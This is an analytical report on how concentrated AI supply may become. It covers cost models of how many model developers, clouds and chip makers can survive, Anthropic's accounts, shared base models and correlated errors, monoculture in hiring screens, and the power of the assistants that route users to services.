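Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to the same model, Claude, so counting them as three model suppliers would be a mistake. Computing can be miscounted in the same way, because Microsoft rents some machines from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers. An assessor can catch these errors by asking whether a seller could keep the service running if its supplier withdrew.

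The company that owns a data centre's chips may not be the one using them. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site, along with part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. An assessor who assumed that SpaceXAI's own models run on these chips would overstate how much computing power those models have. Listing the chips as Anthropic's would hide that a competitor owns them and might not renew the lease.

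Exclusive contracts are easy to miss because the alternatives they rule out still seem to exist. In 2025, a customer who wanted OpenAI's models through a cloud company had to use Microsoft's, even if other clouds had room. Amazon has since begun to offer them too, so every entry on the supplier map needs a date. Exclusive use of a building has a similar effect. Anthropic is probably the only or main user of Amazon's large campus in Indiana, so another developer that needs to move can't assume those machines are available.

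Sometimes the assessor cannot find the owner. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The right entry for such a company is "unknown", because counting it as another independent supplier would make the market look more dispersed than the evidence shows.

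## Estimating how many providers each layer can support

A map of suppliers covers only the companies selling today, but a customer about to depend on one of them also needs some idea of how many will still be in business in a few years. Estimates usually start with costs. A layer tends to have room for only a few firms if each has to spend heavily before its first sale, but it can hold many if costs mostly rise with output.

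### Average cost

Suppose a company spends F on developing a model and then c on each unit it sells. If it sells q units, its average cost is

AC(q) = F/q + c

In an invented example, F is $3 billion and c is $2 per million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. If a company sells 10¹⁵ tokens before the model goes out of date, development adds $3 per million tokens, so the average cost is $5. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the volume has to recover $30 per million tokens, so its average cost is $32. If it matched a price of $5, it would lose $27 on every million tokens.

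The advantage of size shrinks as volumes grow. At 10¹⁶ tokens the average cost is $2.30, and at 10¹⁷ it is $2.03. A rival could overcome a gap of 27 cents with a slightly better product. So a large market can support several firms with similar costs, provided F stays the same.

The same arithmetic explains why many services can share one model. If 1,000 services adapt one $3 billion model for $1 million each, the total cost is $4 billion. If each service trains its own model, the total is about $3 trillion. This saving from producing different services on a shared base is called an economy of scope.

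The comparison overstates the cost of small models, since nobody would spend $3 billion on a model that only schedules operations. Services built on the shared base cost an average of $4 million each, so training separate models is cheaper overall if they average less than that. Once somebody has paid for the base, a separate model has to cost less than $1 million to be cheaper. Some narrow tasks meet this condition, and the translation systems that Drexler described in 2019 would have met it easily. Sharing a base saves money even if no single company owns all thousand services, since separate firms could license it, as the five thousand clinics did in the earlier example.

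### From costs to a number of firms

In 1838, Antoine Augustin Cournot described a market in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the total determines the price. *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of university lecture notes, uses his model to calculate how many identical firms a market can support.

Let the price be 1 − X/S, where X is total sales and S measures the size of the market, and ignore running costs. With n firms, each sells S/(n + 1) and the price is 1/(n + 1). Each firm therefore earns S/(n + 1)² before paying its fixed cost. Firms keep entering as long as those earnings cover F. Because there is no such thing as half a firm, entry stops when n firms can cover the cost and n + 1 cannot, a condition that the textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* also uses. The number of firms is

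N = the whole part of √(S/F) − 1

With S at $100 billion and F at $4 billion, the formula gives four firms. If F rises to $16 billion, it gives 1.5. Only one firm survives, because two would earn $11.1 billion each, which is less than F. The price then rises from a fifth to half of the most any customer would pay. If S also quadruples, to $400 billion, four firms survive again. Growth in the market alone raises the number of firms less than proportionally. If S quadruples while F stays at $4 billion, the number rises from four to nine.

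S is not the firms' revenue. When S is $100 billion, the four firms take in $16 billion between them. Using that $16 billion as S in the formula would wrongly imply that the market can support only one firm.

The formula also assumes fairly gentle competition. If firms with interchangeable products undercut each other until the price only just covers running costs, which economists call Bertrand competition, none of them recovers F and at most one can last. A price war therefore benefits customers at first but suggests they will have fewer suppliers afterwards.

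Adding firms also has a cost, because each one repeats the fixed cost and takes many of its sales from the others. In the lecture notes' example, with S at 1 and F at 1/64, seven firms enter, but three would produce the greatest total benefit. That total does not include the value of a customer's power to refuse, which might justify paying for some of the duplication.

### Applications, clouds and chips

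Companies that build services on somebody else's model have much smaller fixed costs, but the model's owner can affect how many of them survive. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a supplier that charges both an access fee and a fee for each use. Suppose service companies charge 25 per cent more than their running costs. Each then needs revenue of five times its fixed costs to break even. If customers spend $10 billion a year on these services and each company has fixed costs of $10 million a year, there is room for 200 companies. An access fee of another $10 million a year cuts that to 100, even if the model's owner doesn't buy or block any of them. Capping only the access fee may not help much, because Athey and Scott Morton find that the supplier raises the usage fee instead.

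Chips and other equipment make up around 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. A company that wants twice the computing has to buy roughly twice the equipment, so average cost should fall less steeply for a cloud company as it grows than for a model developer. The hyperscalers' large share of computing probably owes more to cheap finance and early access to land and power than to economies of scale.

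Chip design is closer to model development, since both require heavy research before a product can be copied many times. The economists Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. That market excludes other kinds of AI chip, such as Google's TPUs.

### When firms choose their own fixed costs

An AI developer chooses how much to spend on its next model, and spends more when there is more to win, whereas so far we have treated F as set by the technology. The economist John Sutton worked out the consequences of this choice in 1991 and reviewed the research that followed in *Market Structure* (2007). He called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because the firm can't get the money back, and endogenous because the firm chooses the amount.

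When a market doubles in size, a given improvement in quality brings in about twice as much extra revenue. Firms therefore spend more on quality, so newcomers have to as well. Beyond some point, further market growth raises this spending, and the number of firms stops rising. Sutton's main example was advertising, but research that improves a product has the same effect.

Senyuta and Žigić (2012), in *Managing Spillovers*, model this as a three-stage game in which firms pay to enter, choose how much to spend on quality, and then compete for sales. If doubling quality costs four times as much, their equations give a limit of 2.6 firms, so two survive however large the market becomes. If doubling quality costs sixteen times as much, firms gain less from trying to outspend rivals, and three survive.

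Customers may still do well. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives a numerical example in which, as the market grows past a critical size, the number of firms slowly falls and the price rises. Quality rises faster than the price, so buyers get more for their money. A hospital choosing between two excellent suppliers may be better served than one choosing among five mediocre ones, but it has fewer alternatives if the terms get worse.

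Sutton's later work adds that heavy research spending drives out rivals only if the same research helps to win many kinds of customer. If the best chemistry service and the best legal service depend on unrelated research, a specialist in each can survive, much as Drexler's division of labour would suggest. If one general model keeps getting better at both, the biggest spender has an advantage everywhere. The wide use of foundation models suggests the second case is more likely, but specialists could still survive in fields where the useful data is private.

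### Korinek and Vipra's forecast and its revision

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have applied this kind of reasoning to AI twice. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), they concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several can. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

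Fourteen months later, sixteen labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare answers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) therefore described competition as fierce and treated concentration as a future risk. OpenAI's best model would have beaten the fourth-ranked one only about 58 per cent of the time. xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI, reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

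This means the 2023 forecast was badly wrong, at least on timing. It is weaker evidence against the theory, because GPT-4 was old by then, and the number of labs that had passed it is a poor guide to how many could afford to build the next model. OpenAI also still had a significant lead in users and revenue. Korinek and Vipra kept most of their reasons for expecting concentration and added some qualifications.

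Korinek and Vipra base their forecast mainly on the growth of fixed costs. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year. If F triples every year while S only doubles, a market that starts with room for four firms has room for three after a year, two after two years and one after three. If S triples as well, all four stay. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether F or S will grow faster, and their forecast depends heavily on which does.

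They are less worried about data from users, the advantage Drexler saw in large fleets of cars. Such data can improve the next model and so attract more users, but they doubt it is the main source of better models, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can benefit more if extra data soon stops helping. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) is more pessimistic. In its model, the market tips towards natural monopoly once the ratio of this feedback's strength to the speed at which data loses its value passes a threshold. It argues that training on human feedback and on AI-generated data pushes the industry past that threshold. The two views differ mainly on how soon extra data stops being useful, which is hard for anyone outside the labs to measure.

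Korinek and Vipra also expect habit to protect a dominant firm, because users are slow to switch providers. They think AI has little of the network effect that helped social media companies, because a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when another person joins.

Vertical integration, where one company operates at several layers, can lower prices by removing a profit margin at each step, but it can also let the company restrict its rivals' access to something they need. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a provider that gives competing applications worse access than its own, without ever selling below cost. The model has a single dominant provider, although the paper counts three major ones selling to businesses in April 2026. With three, an application that one provider treated badly could switch to another, so the danger is probably smaller than the model implies unless all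 three behave alike.

### When models speed up research

AI differs from earlier digital markets mainly because of what Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop. A lab with better internal models can do research faster, which helps it build a better next model. In 2024, they cited Google's announcement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. They expect the leader to extend its lead unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly.

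The same lead in months gives a larger lead in capability when capability grows faster. If two labs have equal computing power, and each improves at a speed that depends only on how good its own models are, the follower goes through the same stages as the leader a fixed number of months later. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a lab six months behind has 71 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, the same lab has only 25 per cent, and customers have much more reason to prefer the leader.

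The lead grows in months as well only if the leader has some further advantage, such as extra revenue that it spends on computing. The follower can catch up a little by using the leader's models in its own research, if the leader sells them rather than keeping the best one for internal use.

At least one developer expects the use of AI to improve AI to decide the competition. Mowshowitz reads this "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing for its share sale, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails. This resembles the widening gap that Drexler feared private research tools would create.

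### What the accounts show

Anthropic's finances allow a rough test of the cost model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on computing to develop its models and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers, against revenue of $4.5 billion. After the cost of running the models, 40 cents of each dollar of revenue remained. At that margin, Anthropic would have needed revenue of about $10 billion to cover development computing, before salaries and other expenses.

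Anthropic's revenue then grew faster than its costs. Revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as in the first half of 2025. In the second quarter, Tully reports, the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Computing costs fell from about $1.51 per dollar of revenue in 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. We would expect such a fall when a firm spreads a large fixed cost over more sales. But this isn't a clean test, because a better model can also command a higher price, and the 2026 figure doesn't separate development from running costs.

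Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year, mostly from revaluing convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares. Excluding that and some other non-cash items, its operating margin was 10 per cent, and 11 per cent in the third quarter. So at least one developer outside the hyperscalers can cover its costs at the frontier.

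A margin of 10 per cent looks like neither a price war nor a comfortable monopoly, but entry may still be hard. In Sutton's account, firms compete away their profits by spending on quality, and a newcomer has to match that spending. Suppose a newcomer needed $10 billion a year for development and other fixed costs and kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after running costs. It would need $25 billion of annual revenue to break even, more than five times Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

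Renting computers usually makes entry easier, since a small firm pays only for what it needs. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital in the first half of 2026, but its long contracts are close to a fixed cost. Tully counts $441 billion of infrastructure contracts that Anthropic can't cancel, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If demand disappoints, a lab with such large commitments will be tempted to cut prices to keep its computers busy, and smaller rivals may not survive the cuts.

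Investors have so far been willing to fund several competitors at once. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares to the public in January, SpaceX followed in June, and OpenAI will likely do so in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Other firms have dropped out. Amazon and Google hired staff from Adept and Character.ai in 2024, much as Microsoft did from Inflection, and Korinek and Vipra think rising costs were an important reason.

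This pattern could precede either consolidation or a lasting market of four or five labs. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platform markets also began with a first mover, then attracted a crowd of well-funded rivals that lost money for years, and ended with one or a few survivors.

Some evidence suggests that customers are not very loyal. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, a sharp slowdown by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to users disliking several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that business is seasonally slow in those months. If he is right about the models, habit protects a leader less than Korinek and Vipra feared, at least among customers who pay for heavy use.

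Falling prices are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in the twenty months after GPT-4 came out. But PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) warns that an outsider can't tell from a price list whether a cut comes from better economics or a subsidy. Token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of a task when an AI agent works in a loop, rereading its notes and retrying after mistakes. An agent that needs five million tokens at $2 per million costs $10 a task, while a more reliable one that needs half a million tokens at $10 per million costs $5. A cheap entrant may therefore put less pressure on the leaders than its prices suggest.

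### What could make room for more firms

Better algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of quality, so a newcomer can match last year's best model for much less than the leader paid. But the leader can use the same algorithms, and by Sutton's reasoning it will probably put the savings into a better model. Better algorithms should therefore add more suppliers behind the frontier than at it. This helps customers whose work doesn't need the newest model, and how much it helps depends on how far the models anyone can download lag behind the frontier.

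Distillation could do more. A developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gets part of the benefit of a rival's spending without paying for it. Alpaca, a small open model from 2023, was an early example. Economists call such benefits spillovers, and Senyuta and Žigić added them to Sutton's model. In their version, a product's quality is what its maker has paid for plus a fraction of what each rival has paid for. Putting numbers into their equations gives the most firms that can survive in an unlimited market:

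| Fraction of each rival's quality that a firm gets free | Doubling quality costs 4 times as much | Doubling quality costs 16 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 3 | 7 |
| 40% | 8 | No limit |
| 50% or more | No limit | No limit |

Nobody knows which row describes AI, and the model assumes all firms are identical, which labs plainly aren't. Still, the numbers change quickly enough that ease of copying could matter more than market size.

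The leaders can also influence how easy copying is. In Senyuta and Žigić's model, where firms can pay to protect their research, larger spillovers sometimes led to more concentration because firms protected themselves and then invested more heavily. Most AI labs published their findings on model design quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but competition has since made them more secretive. They can also restrict who uses their strongest models, which makes distillation harder.

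Returns to spending may flatten as well. If a model that costs ten times as much is only slightly more useful, firms have less reason to outspend each other, and the right-hand column of the table becomes more relevant. Anthropic's commitments suggest that it, at least, doesn't expect this soon. Something similar could happen if most customers stop noticing improvements.

Flattening alone might not open the market, however. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) separates whether models become interchangeable from how much capital it takes to build one. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, many firms can sell them, as with medicines whose patents have expired. If they are interchangeable but still expensive to build, the market looks more like crude oil, with a few very large producers. Gahntz considers both outcomes plausible, along with a future of specialised frontiers and one in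 which the largest companies keep their lead. He expects the suppliers of chips and computing to do well in all four. An assessor could therefore correctly predict a dozen model developers and still find that most of them rent computing from the same few cloud providers.

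## Checking whether separate services depend on the same model

A clinic may subscribe to two note-taking services so that it has a backup. If both run on the same model, that model's developer can cut off both, and a flaw in the model will affect both sets of notes. If they run on models from different developers that tend to make the same mistakes, the clinic could still change supplier, but the second service would be a poor check on the first. An assessor therefore has to check separately whether one company could stop both services and whether the services tend to make the same mistakes.

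### Specialised parts or one trained whole

Drexler expected specialised parts to do better than one general system, for much the same reasons that firms employ specialists. In a summary of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed. Developers can build a system in stages and decide what each stage does, or train it end to end, adjusting the whole system at once to improve its final output. Shah thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training works better wherever it is possible. It had already proved better in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing, but thought a single general agent would do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

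Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, added that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply to Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of the theory in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how several services would share that work. He also argued that merging many services that need similar faculties would probably be more efficient. He objected only to parts whose roles people must specify or understand, because he expected systems that learn their own internal divisions to do better.

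In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson treats the dispute as a question about the size of natural "lumps", or sets of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if split among several services. Economists ask a similar question about why firms make some things and buy others. A firm tends to make whatever needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Hanson argues that smaller is usually more efficient without such reasons. He compares the critics' expectations with those of Marx and Engels, who thought a few giant firms would end up running everything. He also quotes Peter McCluskey, who was only partly persuaded by Drexler's report because modularity seems less important in machine learning than in ordinary software.

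Hanson's comparison is useful, but a large technical lump does not have to produce giant firms, because many separate companies can license the same model.

### What happened after 2019

The critics were mostly right about language models. One general model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, depending on its instructions. But the products companies build on these models are closer to what Drexler described. A coding agent, for example, usually combines a model with search, tools for running code and limits on what it may change.

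In 2019, McCluskey suggested a more precise test using self-driving cars. He expected a car's main driving software to contain more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was generally right, and fewer than ten if Drexler was wrong about modularity. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry began with separate modules for spotting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. Waymo calls the result "modular spaghetti" and has moved to fewer, larger models.

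Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes three main modules in Waymo's cars. One locates objects quickly and precisely, another uses Google's Gemini model to interpret unusual scenes, and the third decides what the car should do. Waymo trains all three together, so by McCluskey's criterion the critics were right. Tesla and Wayve, a British competitor, each describe their system as a single network.

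Even so, Waymo kept its modules. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single-piece design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy. Separate modules let the car react faster and engineers test each function. A separate AI system also checks every path the car proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Drexler seems to have been right that developers would want parts they could inspect, but he overestimated how many of those parts would need separate training.

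Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes distinct parts built on the same foundation model: a Driver, a Simulator that tests it and a Critic that looks for bad driving. The Critic is there partly so that the Driver doesn't evaluate its own driving. But if the shared model cannot recognise some rare hazard, the Driver may hit it, the Simulator may never generate it and the Critic may never report it. Training each part differently could prevent this, so an assessor would have to test all three on the same hazards to see whether they share the failure.

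### Whether capable AI weakens Hayek's argument

Miller and Drexler based part of their case for a market of modules on Hayek's claim that no central planner could gather what people on the spot know. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this claim by turning local know-how into data that a firm can copy and move, and by letting headquarters process far more of that data than human managers could. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now work this out from its sales data.

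Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a franchise. Contracts can't cover every eventuality, so whoever owns a café has a stronger position when the parties renegotiate, and more reason to put effort into it. Leave local knowledge aside for now. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let α be the share of that effort's value, with one café, that the manager could still obtain without headquarters. Under the model's rule for dividing the proceeds, central ownership adds (λ − 1)/6 to a manager's incentive and removes α/2. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more when

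λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could obtain 20 per cent of the value alone, coordination must make effort more than 60 per cent more valuable. If the manager could obtain nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership can be better even when the gain from coordination is smaller than required, because it gives headquarters more reason to invest.

The result reverses if only the manager can hold the local knowledge and a café is worthless without it. Owning the cafés then gives headquarters no extra incentive, while taking them away from the managers weakens theirs, so the managers should own them. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own it along with the cafés, and the condition above applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence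 largely consistent with this, but discuss conditions that could favour decentralisation.

In the model, the two managers cannot work together without headquarters. Real café owners can form a purchasing cooperative or share a forecasting service, and cheap AI should make this easier. AI could also help managers do more alone. If λ rises from 1.5 to 2 while α rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the threshold moves from 1.6 to 2.2 and coordination still falls short of it. The knowledge must also stay useful after headquarters collects it. If neighbourhood tastes keep changing, somebody has to keep learning them, and a manager who expects to lose the café may not bother.

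The headquarters in this argument belongs to an ordinary firm, not an AI developer. A café chain could centralise all its decisions using an AI model that it could replace within a week. The argument is a good reason to expect more central control inside firms, but power would move to AI developers only if they acquired their customers' knowledge or if customers couldn't easily change models.

### Swapping the model and watching for outages

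An assessor can test how easily a service could change models by running a few hundred of its real tasks, replacing only the base model with one from another developer, and running the tasks again. Suppose a note-taking service gets 94 per cent of its notes right before the swap and 81 per cent afterwards. Engineers then spend two weeks rewriting its instructions and bring it back to 92 per cent. Losing the original model would mean two weeks of work and a two-point drop in accuracy for this service, which would be inconvenient but not ruinous. If the score had stayed at 81 per cent, the original developer would have much more power over the service.

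The replacement should also run on a different cloud, because an outage or dispute at a shared cloud company could stop both versions. Testers should also record the replacement's cost and speed, since one that takes a minute to answer may be useless during a consultation.

Outages give some of the same information without anyone's permission. If two services are each down 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, they should be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If every failure comes from a shared model, they will be down together for about 88 hours a year. A shared cloud or network could also cause joint outages, so the assessor has to find out which layer failed. A change in both services' behaviour on the same day is another clue, because a developer may have updated the model behind them. The absence of shared outages proves little, since a very reliable developer can still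 cut its customers off.

### Comparing mistakes

Comparing wrong answers can reveal a connection that companies haven't disclosed. Right answers are less informative because any two good services will agree on most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

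Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, coming from the same company added about two percentage points of agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than five. One pair, from Google and the AI company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An assessor who saw such a result should ask both companies whether their models share a base, because the result alone doesn't prove that they do.

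Unrelated models can agree in their mistakes because some questions are hard for every model. Imagine two unrelated models that always answer 50 easy questions correctly and each have an even chance of answering each of 50 hard ones correctly. On average, both will be wrong on about 12 questions, although a calculation based only on their overall accuracy of 75 per cent predicts about six. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for difficulty in data from the same two leaderboards. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models became slightly less alike than chance would predict.

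However, this correction can hide real dependence. Nobody can observe difficulty directly, so Jo and colleagues inferred it from which questions the models missed. When they included only OpenAI's models, the questions that those models all missed looked hard, and the models seemed independent. Their similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The Helm models may therefore be more independent than the raw figures suggest, or they may be so similar that the correction hides their similarity. Assessors should include models from as many developers as they can and report results with and without the correction.

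Forecasting errors look even more alike, but the evidence is weaker. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But it calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast. Because the outcome is the same for every model, two forecasters who independently answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of 1.

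### When many organisations make the same decision

People can lose their alternatives when many organisations rely on the same judgement, even if the organisations are separate. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used the same screening company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the company's models recommended candidates based on the results.

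On average, the models rejected 42 per cent of applications. If every decision were independent and had that rejection rate, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four positions would get no recommendations. In fact, 10 per cent got none. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got none, compared with about 0.02 per cent if decisions were independent at the average rate.

Forty-two of the models served more than one company, but few applicants encountered the same model at two employers. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days. Checking only whether the models were different would have missed this, so an assessor also has to trace shared data.

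Bommasani and colleagues then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation included only jobs that overlapped with each person's actual applications, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

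For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which had no single screener in common. The rejections there closely matched what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence against the shared screener than it seems, because the economists had made their invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one will get more rejections even from unconnected employers. This probably explains some of the 4 per cent, just as hard questions explain some shared errors.

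Using different models may not restore much variety. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none, though some of them may have been poor candidates for that job. In another simulation, where each firm hired one person, a single shared model benefited successful applicants because the same people received several offers and could choose the job they liked best.

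In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm raises the risk that someone will be excluded from every opportunity. The hiring data make that risk hard to dismiss entirely, but they don't show how much of the exclusion would disappear if employers used separate screeners. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research finding that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about the same person. Employers might therefore be able to get more varied decisions without losing accuracy if they chose models for how they differ as well as how accurate they are.

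### Open-weight and small models as a second base

An open-weight model is one that a customer can download and run without the developer's servers. This protects the customer from a sudden price rise, a quiet change to the model or a cut-off. The model is a useful backup only if it does the job well enough. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that, since January, the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was comparable to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025. New open-weight and closed models have been released since June, so the figure may have changed.

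As with the gaps between labs, a four-month lag matters more when progress is fast. If capability doubles every three months, a model four months behind has only 40 per cent of the leader's capability. A clinic that was satisfied with its notes four months ago may not care, but a company selling the best available coding agent probably will. Four months is also an average, and the lag varies between tasks, so the swap test is a better guide for any particular service.

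The customer also needs machines to run the spare on. Epoch AI reports an informal estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world can supply is growing three- to fourfold. A customer who plans to rent machines after losing its usual supplier may find none available, particularly if other customers have lost the same supplier.

Several services built on open-weight models can still share a base model. On the Helm benchmark, one of Meta's Llama models and a model based on a closely related Llama gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both missed. If ten companies each adapt the same Llama model and sell the result under their own names, customers may get much the same mistakes from all ten.

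Small specialised models are cheaper to run, and a customer can sometimes afford to train one for a narrow task on its own data. But many are distilled from larger models. Waymo uses this "teacher-student" method for the models that run in its cars. A hospital using a student model could keep running it after losing access to the teacher, but might have no way to train an equally good replacement.

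Downloaded open-weight models have a similar limitation. Their developer cannot delete the customer's copy, but can stop publishing new versions or release them on worse terms. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the leading models today and nobody releases another, it will be sixteen months behind in a year. Customers can keep adapting the old version, which may be enough for a long time for stable work such as sorting forms. For work that depends on recent capabilities, they need another developer who is willing and able to train the next model. An assessor should find out who that would be.

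## Checking who controls the layer that connects services to users

A courier company could train its own model and run it on its own computers, without relying on any AI developer, and still get most of its orders through somebody else's assistant. The operator of that assistant can stop sending the company customers. The assistant is part of the orchestration layer. In Drexler's picture of services as tiles, this layer sends each request to the nearest suitable tile, and its operator decides what counts as nearest.

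### From a request to a result

Suppose a user asks an assistant to get a parcel across town by five o'clock without spending too much. The software goes through roughly six steps, and the operator has some power over the couriers at each one.

| Step | What the assistant does | What its operator could do to a courier |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Turns the words into a task with a deadline and a budget | Exclude it, by setting a budget or a condition that only a partner meets |
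| Choice of service | Compares couriers and picks one | Favour its own courier or one that pays; leave others out of the directory |
| Permission | Asks the user to share an address or connect an account | Delay it with extra warnings and approval screens |
| Payment | Pays from a stored card | Tax it with a commission; hold the money for a few days |
| Memory | Stores the address, the choice and any complaint | Favour last time's courier by default; keep the customer's history from the others |
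| Return of the result | Reports that the parcel is on its way | Leave out the courier's name; pass on its updates late |

An operator could do these things but may choose not to, as the payment step shows. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 for its personal agents, which it calls dots. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items and total before each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, called a token, which the business charges as usual. The business still sets its prices and handles returns. Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI takes no cut at first. However, the user approves a purchase the agent has already chosen, so the approval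 does not stop the agent from passing over other shops.

Companies already pay to be visible when users are choosing. 吳 (2026), in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*, reports Sensor Tower figures showing that ad spending in ChatGPT rose 165 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026. The largest advertiser was the travel company Expedia, and its rival Booking Holdings came third. ChatGPT still had only about 0.5 per cent of American digital advertising, against 22 per cent for Facebook. Payment can also take less obvious forms. Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, says that some licensing deals between AI companies and news publishers help the publishers appear prominently in answers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and so benefits if people keep visiting websites.

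A hidden preference is harder to find than an advertisement, but an assessor can test for one. The assessor picks ten couriers with the same price and delivery time, then sends the same request a hundred times from new accounts, shuffling the order in which the couriers appear. Without a preference, each courier should be chosen about ten times. If one is chosen forty times, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the assessor should ask the operator whether that courier paid.

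### Ten couriers and one assistant

People have good reason to settle on one assistant. It works better once it knows their address and tastes and has access to their email, and they would have to set up a second one in the same way. Many will also keep whatever came with their phone or their job. A service such as a courier can't choose which assistant its customers use, so it has to be available on all the popular ones. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Each assistant's operator is the only route to its users, even when several operators compete to sign them up.

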